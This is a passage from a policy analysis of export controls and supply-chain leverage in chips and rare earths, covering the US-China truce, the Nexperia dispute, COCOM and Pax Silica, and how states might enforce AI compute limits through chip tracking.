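Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, but three weeks later he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. In return, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, as FDD's *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025) explains. According to the White House statement reported by Fortune (2025), the United States also dropped the 100% tariff and extended its pause on some existing tariffs.

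These concessions reversed measures that the United States had introduced or threatened in 2025. The older controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools stayed in place, so retaliation mostly restored the position from before the trade war. Trump went further in December 2025, when he said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than the H20. He did not present this as part of the truce, so it's unclear how much rare earths influenced his decision.

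China has since extended the suspensions, but only briefly. On 9 November 2026 it postponed the October controls until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended the suspension of a separate ban on selling gallium and some other materials to the United States, which is now suspended until 27 January. China had announced that ban in December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The ban on supplying American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The licensing system from April 2025 also remains, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

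| Chinese control | Announced | Position in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dual-use goods for American military users | December 2024 | In force | Global Times |
| No gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials for the United States; stricter checks on graphite | December 2024 | On hold until 27 January 2027 | Global Times |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force | Global Rift |
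| Licences for five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery materials and foreign-made goods | October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 | Global Rift; AsiaOne |

The rare-earth controls that stopped factories in 2025 remain in force despite the truce. China can restore the pressure without announcing anything by taking longer to process each export license application.

### The Nexperia dispute

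Nexperia, which is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use by the billion. The United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia. Dutch court records show that American officials had warned in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption.

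On 30 September 2025, the day after the rule came out, the Dutch economy minister took the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The minister used a law that no Dutch government had invoked since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says Nexperia's chief executive had been improperly moving money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive and put nearly all the company's shares under a trustee.

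China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished products on 4 October. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that cuts, packages and tests the chips. AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) reports that Honda had to stop production at a factory in Mexico. Carmakers elsewhere warned they were running low on chips. China promised to resume the exports as part of its truce with the United States. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, calling the suspension a constructive step.

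The Netherlands has a far more valuable monopoly in lithography but did not publicly threaten to use it. Withholding the older machines that ASML still sells to China would have cost the company billions, in a dispute over parts that often sell for a few cents. The Dutch also had little say in the settlement, because two larger states ended the export ban in their own bargain.

Nexperia has not recovered. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so the Chinese side found local suppliers, and its head expects the three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. In November 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines of up to €300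 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

Each side has spent a year replacing the half of the company that the other controls, though neither government asked for this. If both sides succeed, neither will be able to stop the other's production again.

### How South Korea replaced Japanese chemicals

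In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: photoresist for lithography, hydrogen fluoride for cleaning and etching silicon wafers, and fluorinated polyimide for flexible screens. Japan said it was worried about South Korea's export controls, but most observers linked the decision to South Korean court rulings that Japanese companies must compensate people forced to work for them during the Second World War.

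No South Korean chip factory had to close. Japan approved its first shipment of photoresist within about five weeks, and Samsung and SK hynix had some stock. But the scare prompted the South Korean government to pay for research and the chipmakers to help local suppliers test their chemicals. Before then, the chipmakers had little reason to risk a production line on an unfamiliar chemical.

The results varied widely by material. According to South Korean trade figures, Japan's share of the country's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42% in 2018 to about 8% in 2022, while its share of photoresist imports fell only from 93% to 77%. Companies also bought more EUV photoresist from Belgium, but the factory there belonged largely to JSR, a Japanese company. Buying from Belgium helped protect them from controls on exports from Japan, but the Japanese government might still have put pressure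 on JSR.

Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after South Korea elected a president who wanted better relations. Japanese suppliers of hydrogen fluoride did not regain all their lost business. Japan had used its leverage in a dispute about wartime labour without getting the court rulings reversed, and it would have less leverage in any later dispute.

Rare earths have been harder to replace. China held back shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by financing Lynas, an Australian mining company. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade, but it still got almost all its dysprosium and terbium from China. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, the main American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without the guarantee, China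 could have made the new supply unprofitable by selling its own more cheaply.

### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei's Ascend chips, the best-known substitute for Nvidia's accelerators, relied on foreign parts at first. The research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, and found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix, despite American restrictions on supplying these parts. Huawei now uses memory it developed itself, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

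A single Ascend chip is still well behind Nvidia's best. Huawei's 2025 specification for its next major chip, the 960, lists a speed of two petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or two million billion operations per second. Nvidia's H100 reached about the same speed in 2022 and its B200 more than doubled it in 2024, although the 960 has more memory than either. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has moved the 960's training version forward by nine months, so it should arrive early in 2027.

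Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the computing speed of Nvidia's 72-chip system from the same period, but uses nearly four times as much electricity. The extra electricity use is tolerable in China, which has been adding power stations quickly. The greater problem is that this approach needs many chips, which Chinese factories have trouble making.

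Huawei doesn't publish its output. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million processor dies for the whole Ascend range. A die is one piece of silicon, and each 910C contains two. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, nevertheless said in September that the company had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to the Russian news report ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), although Huawei acknowledged that Nvidia's Chinese sales are hard to measure. Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Beijing has helped by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips even when Washington allowed it.

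Chinese AI developers may still lack chips even when domestic chipmakers hold a high share of the home market. A threat to cut off Nvidia's chips means little to a company that has already rebuilt its software for Ascend, but an offer of more computing power could still appeal to one on Huawei's waiting list. American leverage over these developers has therefore shifted from threatening to cut off chips to offering computing power, and the offer loses value as Huawei's output grows.

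### When every country looks for a substitute

South Korea and China each had good reasons to become less dependent. Clayton and colleagues use a model of coercion and fragmentation to show why such decisions can leave everyone worse off when many countries make them separately.

In one model, a hegemon provides a service, such as a payment network, that becomes more useful as more countries use it. Each country can also subsidise an inferior system at home. Suppose using the hegemon's service is worth 100 to a country and its home system is worth 60. Once the country depends on the service, the hegemon can demand concessions worth up to 40, which would leave the country no better off than with its home system. A government that expects this has no reason to become dependent. In the simplest version of the model, every country bans the hegemon's service, the hegemon loses all its power, and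 the world loses the benefits of a shared system.

In less extreme cases the damage builds gradually. Each country that leaves makes the shared service less useful to the others, which gives them more reason to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Something similar could happen with chips because each generation costs so much to develop. If chipmakers in several blocs each pay for their own lithography research, each has fewer customers to spread the cost over.

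The hegemon can do better by limiting its own demands. If it could credibly promise never to take more than a fifth of the service's value, the country would keep 80, more than the 60 it gets at home, and the hegemon would collect 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues use this to explain why powerful states support international organisations that restrict them. They think weaker commitment to these organisations' rules may be one reason countries are now trying so hard to be independent.

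Countries can also get much of the security without giving up much trade. In a simplified version of the estimates, moving one dollar of spending away from the hegemon reduces its power in proportion to

1 / [(s − 1)(1 − w)],

where w is the hegemon's share of foreign supply and s is again the elasticity of substitution. If two inputs are equally hard to replace, a dollar moved away from a supplier with 90% of the market reduces exposure seven times as much as a dollar moved away from one with 30%. A government that diversified its few most concentrated inputs would therefore gain far more security per dollar than one that subsidised every stage of chipmaking at home.

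The model has only one hegemon, and nobody retaliates. With two hegemons, a country that leaves one's system may join the other's, which could worsen fragmentation or give both hegemons a reason to demand less. The formula also assumes that countries can diversify gradually. South Korea could do this with hydrogen fluoride, but a country that pays only part of the cost of developing an EUV machine doesn't get a machine.

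### When dependence led to restraint

Mutual dependence did not stop governments from starting any of these disputes. The United States raised tariffs in April 2025 although its officials had known for at least fifteen years that China dominated rare earths. It issued the Affiliates Rule during a truce that the rare-earth controls had helped bring about. Each government apparently expected the other to back down, and in April they kept raising tariffs well past the point where most trade became unprofitable.

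Dependence shortened the worst phases. The October confrontation lasted only three weeks because American carmakers had already learned from shortages how damaging a longer one would be, and either leader could end it by suspending a rule. The Nexperia export ban ended almost as quickly for the same reasons, but legal and management disputes kept the company divided after the governments reached an agreement.

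The dispute between Japan and South Korea was milder and lasted far longer. South Korean chipmakers were important customers for Japanese chemicals, and Japan never stopped the shipments for long. Since no factories closed, neither government was under much pressure to settle. In November 2019, South Korea came within hours of ending its agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, and the licence rules stayed in place for more than three years. Shared dependence seems to have limited the harm but done little to resolve the dispute.

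These cases probably make dependence look less effective at deterring threats than it is, because a government that decides against making a threat for fear of retaliation rarely announces it. The United States has not substantially tightened its chip controls since 2024, which could reflect fear of losing rare earths or a desire to sell more chips.

The current truce is cautious. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned to meet again at a G20 summit, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026), but China has extended its suspensions by only two months at a time. Short extensions let China reconsider after each round of talks, and they give foreign companies a reason to keep paying for other suppliers.

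### What trade disputes leave for safety

Suppose several states wanted to make access to advanced chips depend on safety inspections. A country would weigh everything they asked for against the harm of losing the chips. If it would give up at most 30 units of value for access and had already made trade concessions worth 25, it would accept inspections only if their burden was no more than 5. If the burden was greater, it would refuse them, even if every government involved considered them reasonable.

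Trade disputes also affect whether anyone believes the threat. The United States justified its AI chip controls on national security grounds, then allowed H20 sales in what its own commerce secretary described as an exchange for magnets. A government facing a similar threat over a safety violation might reasonably respond by restricting minerals and waiting for a deal. The deal could restore supplies of both chips and minerals without addressing the violation, since car factories would run short of parts within weeks while the danger from an untested AI model might still be hypothetical.

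A penalty for breaking safety rules has to remain available for years, and if it works well, nobody will need to use it. But trade negotiators want results before the next summit, and each time they use the chip supply as leverage, they encourage the other side to build substitutes that would make a later safety penalty harmless.

Threats to cut off supply survive repeated use better when the input is hard to replace. China could use rare earths as leverage in both April and October 2025 because nobody can build a new refining industry for dysprosium in six months. EUV lithography has provided leverage for longer still, while hydrogen fluoride lost much of its value as leverage after one dispute. States that wanted a lasting penalty for safety violations would therefore do best to rely on the inputs that take longest to replace, and to keep them out of trade negotiations. Clayton and colleagues'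 result on self-restraint suggests that this restraint could serve even a dominant state's own interests, as long as others believed its promise. But the states with the most leverage would have to stop using it to negotiate over tariffs, market access and other goals that their voters notice sooner, and no court or international body could make them keep that promise.

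## Coalitions of states that each hold a necessary input

States that each hold a necessary input could agree on one set of safety conditions for advanced chips and cut off anyone who broke them. They could also discourage each other from using that leverage in trade disputes. If the Netherlands started trading access to lithography machines for tariff cuts, South Korea and Taiwan could threaten to withhold something in response.

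Fewer states are needed to cut a country off from advanced chips than to agree on a common safety rule. The Netherlands alone could stop a country from equipping new factories for the most advanced chips, and a coalition would mainly need Taiwan and the United States to stop it from buying finished ones. But a common rule also has to bind the members' own AI developers, and nearly all the leading developers outside China are American. The other suppliers could in theory force an unwilling United States to accept the rule by withholding parts from American companies, but they would lose their biggest customers and perhaps their main military ally.

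### Vetoes, payments and free riders

If a rule needs the consent of n states, and each independently agrees with probability p, then all of them agree with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.8, all three states in a group of three agree 51% of the time, and all five in a group of five agree 33%.

| Number of states | Chance that all agree, p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
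| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 28% |

Governments don't decide independently. If all five states followed the same ally, they would all accept a rule 80% of the time, and the chance for most coalitions is probably between 33% and 80%. The calculation also treats every refusal as final. States that deal with each other repeatedly can try again after an election or with better wording. With a 33% chance each time, three independent attempts would give five states a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Trying again helps much less when a state refuses because the rule would hurt it.

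A state that loses a majority vote still has its necessary input and can withhold it from the winners, so majority voting is not an easy fix, even though five states have a 74% chance of producing at least four votes in favour. Voting works better for decisions about shared money or facilities, where the loser has less to take away.

The others can also pay a reluctant state to agree. Suppose inspections are worth 5 each to two states and cost a third state 3. If the two pay the third 2 each, all three gain. They could instead link the inspections to a research programme that is worth 6 to the third state and costs the others 1 each, which also leaves everyone better off. But the inspections can't happen without the third state, so it can hold out for nearly all of the 10 that the other two stand to gain. And if the inspections are linked to the research programme, a quarrel over the programme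 can end them.

Free-riding is harder to solve with payments, because a state benefits from other countries' precautions whether or not it takes any itself. In a hypothetical group of five states, enforcing a safety rule costs a state 10 a year in lost sales and retaliation, and each state that enforces it provides a safety benefit worth 4 to every state, including itself.

| States enforcing the rule | Net gain for each enforcer | Gain for each free rider |
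|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | n/a |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |

If all five states enforce the rule, one can raise its gain from 10 to 16 by stopping. A second can then raise its gain from 6 to 12 by stopping too. The other three have reason to continue, because if one more stopped, the last two would lose by enforcing the rule and would probably stop as well.

Repeated dealing can keep all five in if each expects the others to stop as well when it deserts. A deserter would then get 16 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 10 every year. A member therefore stays if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16, where δ again measures how much it cares about the future. This requires a δ of only 0.375. But the remaining four still gain 6 each by carrying on, so a potential deserter may not believe they would stop. They would do better to punish the deserter alone, which they can do by withholding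 a necessary input from it while still supplying the rest.

An outside power that wants to prevent agreement has an easier task, since it only needs to change one member's mind. If pressure lowers one state's probability of agreeing from 0.8 to 0.4, the chance that all five agree falls from 33% to 16%. Taiwan and South Korea would be obvious targets in a chip coalition aimed partly at China, as both were more exposed to China than to the United States in Clayton and colleagues' estimates.

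### One leader or a small group

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the world economy needed a single stabiliser. Between the wars, Britain could no longer do this and the United States was not yet willing to, so nobody kept markets open or lent to countries in trouble. Political scientists developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international order depends on one leading state that gains enough from it to maintain it. In the example above, a state that gained 12 from its own enforcement would enforce the rule even if nobody else did.

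The political scientist Duncan Snidal disagreed in a 1985 article, *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory*. The theory assumes that the other states cannot act together, and Snidal saw no good reason to assume this when only a few large states matter. A small group can supply the order if its members gain more than they contribute, even if every other state free-rides. The smallest such group in the example has three members. A leader's decline may help, because states that used to rely on it now have to contribute or go without.

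Snidal also pointed out that a leader strong enough to provide order is strong enough to make others contribute to it, so the benefits may go mostly to the leader. That concern applies to a hub state that sets AI rules alone.

Only a few states hold chip inputs that would take many years to replace, which favours Snidal's argument. But someone still has to call the meetings, draft the rules and face the first retaliation.

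### COCOM

The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. It began work in Paris in January 1950, without a treaty. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

The members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. They had to agree unanimously to change a list or to grant an exception that let a member's company sell a restricted item. One member could therefore stop the committee from adding an item or block another member's sale of an item already on the list. This favoured the member most satisfied with the existing list, usually the United States. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States refused nearly all exceptions for Soviet customers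 until 1989. It had been less strict in the late 1970s, when it requested more exceptions than any other member.

The committee was informal, and its dependence on members' consent was its weak point. It had stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union, and Britain tried for years to get them relaxed. In 1957 Britain stopped applying the extra restrictions, and most of the other members soon followed. An American law of 1951, the Battle Act, threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents regularly waived the penalty because the United States also needed its allies.

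The best-known breach took place in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computerised controllers. The exporters got their licences by describing the equipment as simpler than it was. COCOM had no inspectors and learned of the sale only when an employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to it in late 1985.

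The story became public in 1987, and members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, less than $20,000, and gave two employees suspended sentences. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred the parent companies from most US government contracts. Japan raised its penalties and hired more licensing staff.

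The sale may not have done much damage. Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived, and Norwegian police reported that companies in several other member states had made similar sales. COCOM had no penalties of its own, and the penalties for this sale were serious because the American market was so large. A coalition without the United States would need another way to punish its own members' companies.

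COCOM supports hegemonic stability theory in that the United States did most of the work of pressing members to comply and punishing violations. But the allies accepted a common list of export controls largely because they also feared the Soviet Union, and the United States could not make them follow the China rules once they no longer thought those rules were useful. When the Soviet threat disappeared, the members agreed to close the committee, which ended on 31 March 1994.

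Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in Vienna in 1996. It covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members set common control lists by consensus, but each government decides for itself which sales to license. A member that refuses a sale may have to tell the others, but another member can still make the sale.

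Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot veto each other's exports, as COCOM's members could, but each can still veto changes to the shared control lists. Russia has used this veto to obstruct updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. From 2024, the United States, several European countries and Japan introduced similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools through their own laws, without waiting for consensus. The Netherlands and Japan had already aligned their rules on chipmaking tools with those of the United States in 2023.

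Membership poses a similar problem for AI safety. If China joined a coalition that decided by consensus, it could block rules aimed at Chinese developers. If it stayed out, the coalition would be easier to run, but the country that released nearly half of the frontier models in 2025 would have no say in its decisions.

### What middle powers might pool

Most recent proposals for coalitions in AI concern middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and the larger European countries, which have important industries but cannot build the whole AI supply chain alone. These countries mainly worry about losing access. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to restrict two of its most capable models to American citizens. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the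 models for everyone until the government lifted the controls (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026).

García-Herrero and Dutta describe an "N−2 problem", in which only two of the world's N states, the United States and China, can attempt to control the whole AI supply chain, and the rest depend on one or both of them. They compared seven economies on eleven stages of AI production and seven tools of governance, such as regulation. The EU and India were strong in governance and weak in production, while Taiwan was the reverse. They propose coordinated specialisation, in which such states contribute what they do best to a shared system under common rules instead of each trying to build everything.

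The states would also jointly own enough computing power to keep critical services running if a supplier withdrew. García-Herrero and Dutta accept that a coalition of dependent countries would still depend on the two powers, but argue that pooling resources would let it survive a cut-off for long enough to negotiate. This is right for chips the coalition already has, because a foreign government cannot easily take back an installed processor. It is less convincing when the coalition needs more chips. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings notes that this leaves it exposed to American law.

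In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Siyi Liu of Cambridge's Bennett School puts more weight on making products together. Liu proposes "balanced interdependence", in which each country in a small, trusted group supplies a different part of a product. Liu's example is photonics, which uses light to carry data for AI chips. Soitec in France makes the base material, Tower Semiconductor in Israel makes wafers, and Lumentum in the United States and Sivers in Sweden make lasers. Liu thinks an even spread of leverage would deter the superpowers from coercing anyone.

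Equal leverage among the partners could discourage them from coercing one another, because each has something to lose. It protects them less against an outsider, which can still target the partner that is easiest to pressure. Liu relies on trust to hold the group together, but Liu's own cautionary example, Japan and South Korea in 2019, shows that two allies of the same superpower can lack that trust.

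Brookings gives more attention to how a coalition would make decisions. Under its "modular sovereignty" proposal, Europe, Japan and South Korea would share large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each country kept control of how it used the results. Members would get access in proportion to what they contributed, which addresses free-riding. Major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could dominate the coalition or block a decision. Governments would also promise to buy from the shared projects. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and 1% of that would be about €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for Europe's planned AI "gigafactories".

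Brookings contrasts two European precedents. Airbus had a balance sheet, a company responsible for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a cloud project, had a standards association and many working groups but never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. The comparison makes a good case for funded shared projects, but it is less relevant to safety rules because they don't involve selling a product.

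These plans mostly avoid using the chokepoints as leverage. Brookings argues that lithography, memory and chip materials "should not be treated as instruments of pressure", because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It expects Washington to react even to a cautious coalition, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences, threatening tariffs on semiconductors or using security ties to keep countries from joining.

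The superpowers can also win countries over with good terms. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies: specialising in one stage of the chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other middle powers, and hedging by buying from several sides. The United Arab Emirates aligned with the United States, using its money and energy to obtain American data centres and access to advanced models. Chatham House warns that an aligned state has few options if its patron's priorities change. Even so, a country that gets good terms has a better alternative to a coalition, and so less reason to join one or make sacrifices for it. Chatham House also thinks small groups, such as the Nordic or Gulf states, may coordinate more easily than the whole EU, which is consistent with their having fewer members who could veto a decision.

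*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies three "technological swing states", which try to work with both superpowers. South Korea delays and hedges. It persuaded the United States to let Samsung and SK hynix keep sending American equipment to their factories in China, although Washington later replaced the open-ended permission with yearly approvals. Singapore works with different partners on different subjects and offers testing and certification frameworks that companies from several blocs can use. India tries to change what the debate is about, and used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift attention from AI's risks towards development.

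Tran's most useful idea for safety is that a third country with respected auditors could check American and Chinese claims about their AI systems, since the two countries cannot easily check each other's. South Korea or Singapore might be acceptable to both. Tran's cases show these states gaining time and influence, but none has yet verified an American or Chinese frontier model on the other's behalf.

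### Pax Silica

The largest existing coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed first, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and there were 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). France had at first opposed joining.

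The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains few measurable commitments. Its signatories express support for partnerships across the supply chain, from minerals to frontier models, and for reducing "excessive dependencies", cooperating against unfair pricing and protecting sensitive technology. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that adds no new semiconductor policy.

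Ten members went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They agreed on a common description of the technologies and infrastructure that need protection and proposed five working groups. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text imposes no automatic trade bans or treaty obligations. The members could turn their shared description into a common control list like COCOM's, but they would have to negotiate it.

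| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1950–1994 | Since 1996 | Since December 2025 |
| Members | 17 at the end | 42 | 25 by August 2026 |
| Common control list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Veto over another member's sales | Yes | No | No |
| Joint penalties for a breach | No | No | No |

Pax Silica's inner group does not include Taiwan, which dominates advanced chip fabrication, or the Netherlands, which dominates EUV lithography. Neither was among the seven founders or the ten San Francisco signatories. If the aim were shared control over the stages that are hardest to replace, they would be the first two countries to invite. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, but that the US State Department has always described it as being more about AI than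 semiconductors.

For now, Pax Silica appears to be organized around the United States, which started it, calls the meetings and has tried to decide what else members may join. In July 2026 China launched a rival World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Kazakhstan joined both. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters then obtained a draft State Department letter telling partner countries that signing the Pax Silica Declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" that conflict with it. It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter. Brookings observes that the draft doesn't name China, so the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers.

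The pressure has not obviously worked. bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were pushing back. Four days after the Reuters story, the Kazakh academy of sciences agreed to work more closely with its Chinese counterpart on AI. Neither country supplies a stage of chipmaking that others would struggle to replace, so Washington has little to gain from a large concession to keep them. It does offer smaller rewards. The U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) would fund help with AI in Panama first and then in other signatory countries.

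The partners have no formal check on American policy. The Pax Silica Declaration would not stop Congress from passing the MATCH Act over Dutch and Japanese objections, whereas COCOM's members could veto an American company's sale. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands do have bargaining power over the United States, but it comes from their factories and would exist without Pax Silica.

China calls the group a blockade. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes the ten signatories as an "exclusive small circle". That description of the membership is accurate, but the declaration leaves trade unchanged, so it is not yet a blockade.

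### Leverage for safety

None of these coalitions has made supplies depend on how safely a country develops AI. COCOM and the 2023 alignment on chip tools served military security by keeping technology from a rival. A Soviet factory could not have regained access by accepting inspections, nor can a Chinese chipmaker today.

Pax Silica may make common safety rules harder to agree on. Thirty-five countries have signed its separate AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A signatory could still require tests for the few most powerful models, but it would have to argue that such a rule was not strict. One of the proposed San Francisco working groups would deal with "security and resilience", which could include model safety, though the declaration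 is mainly about theft, sabotage and hostile control of the supply chain.

The middle-power proposals are more compatible with safety rules but mostly pursue other goals. Brookings' list includes shared testing, and García-Herrero and Dutta want the pooled computers to be able to evaluate models as well as run them. Both would help governments check a developer's claims, but neither plan would deny chips to a developer that failed a test. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warns in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers that miss out on AI's benefits might restrict ASML's exports to slow AI development for everyone, but calls this a "desperation move". A government that wanted to slow all AI development might have little interest in restoring supplies to developers who passed a safety test.

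Suppliers of nuclear technology have made inspections a condition of trade. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to any country that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as a nuclear-weapon state, unless that country opens all its nuclear activities to international inspectors. Rivals in the group could agree on this because none of them wanted more countries to have the bomb, and an agency with trained inspectors already existed. AI has no such agency, and its leading developers are in the countries that would have to write the rule.

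The group decides by consensus, but its most powerful member still obtained an exception to the rule. In 2008 the United States wanted to sell nuclear technology to India, which had nuclear weapons and still kept some of its reactors closed to inspectors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand opposed an exemption, then gave way after heavy American lobbying. China has since built more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full inspections either. China says an agreement it made before joining the group allows this.

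## Enforcing limits on compute under each structure

Suppose several states agreed that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without approved safeguards. To enforce the rule, they would have to count AI chips as factories make them, record who buys them, confirm where they are, identify who rents them, inspect data centres and penalise violators. A state that controls a hub can count chips and penalise violators largely on its own. The other steps depend more on the countries where the chips end up, many of which make nothing the supply chain needs.

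Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days.

### From the factory to the penalty

Advanced chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few factories make them. In a hub structure, the United States could order Nvidia to report every chip and use the foreign direct product rule to demand the same of TSMC. In a co-production structure, Taiwan would count the finished chips, South Korea would count most of their memory, and each could check the other's figures. For example, Nvidia's B200 uses eight stacks of memory. If memory makers shipped eight million stacks for it and Taiwan reported only 900,000 chips, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 800,000 stacks. Neither structure would help anyone count the chips Huawei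 makes in China unless China cooperated.

Manufacturers already give their chips serial numbers, but there is no international registry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes creating one, then using random audits to follow each chip from owner to owner. This would help because Nvidia sells many chips to server makers, which resell them to cloud companies. The United States can demand records from any company that would suffer from losing American technology. Co-producing states can demand them from their own exporters, but the last sale often takes place outside the United States and the co-producing states.

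Location checks are further along. A computer at a known site can send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not closer, unless someone has copied its cryptographic key. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

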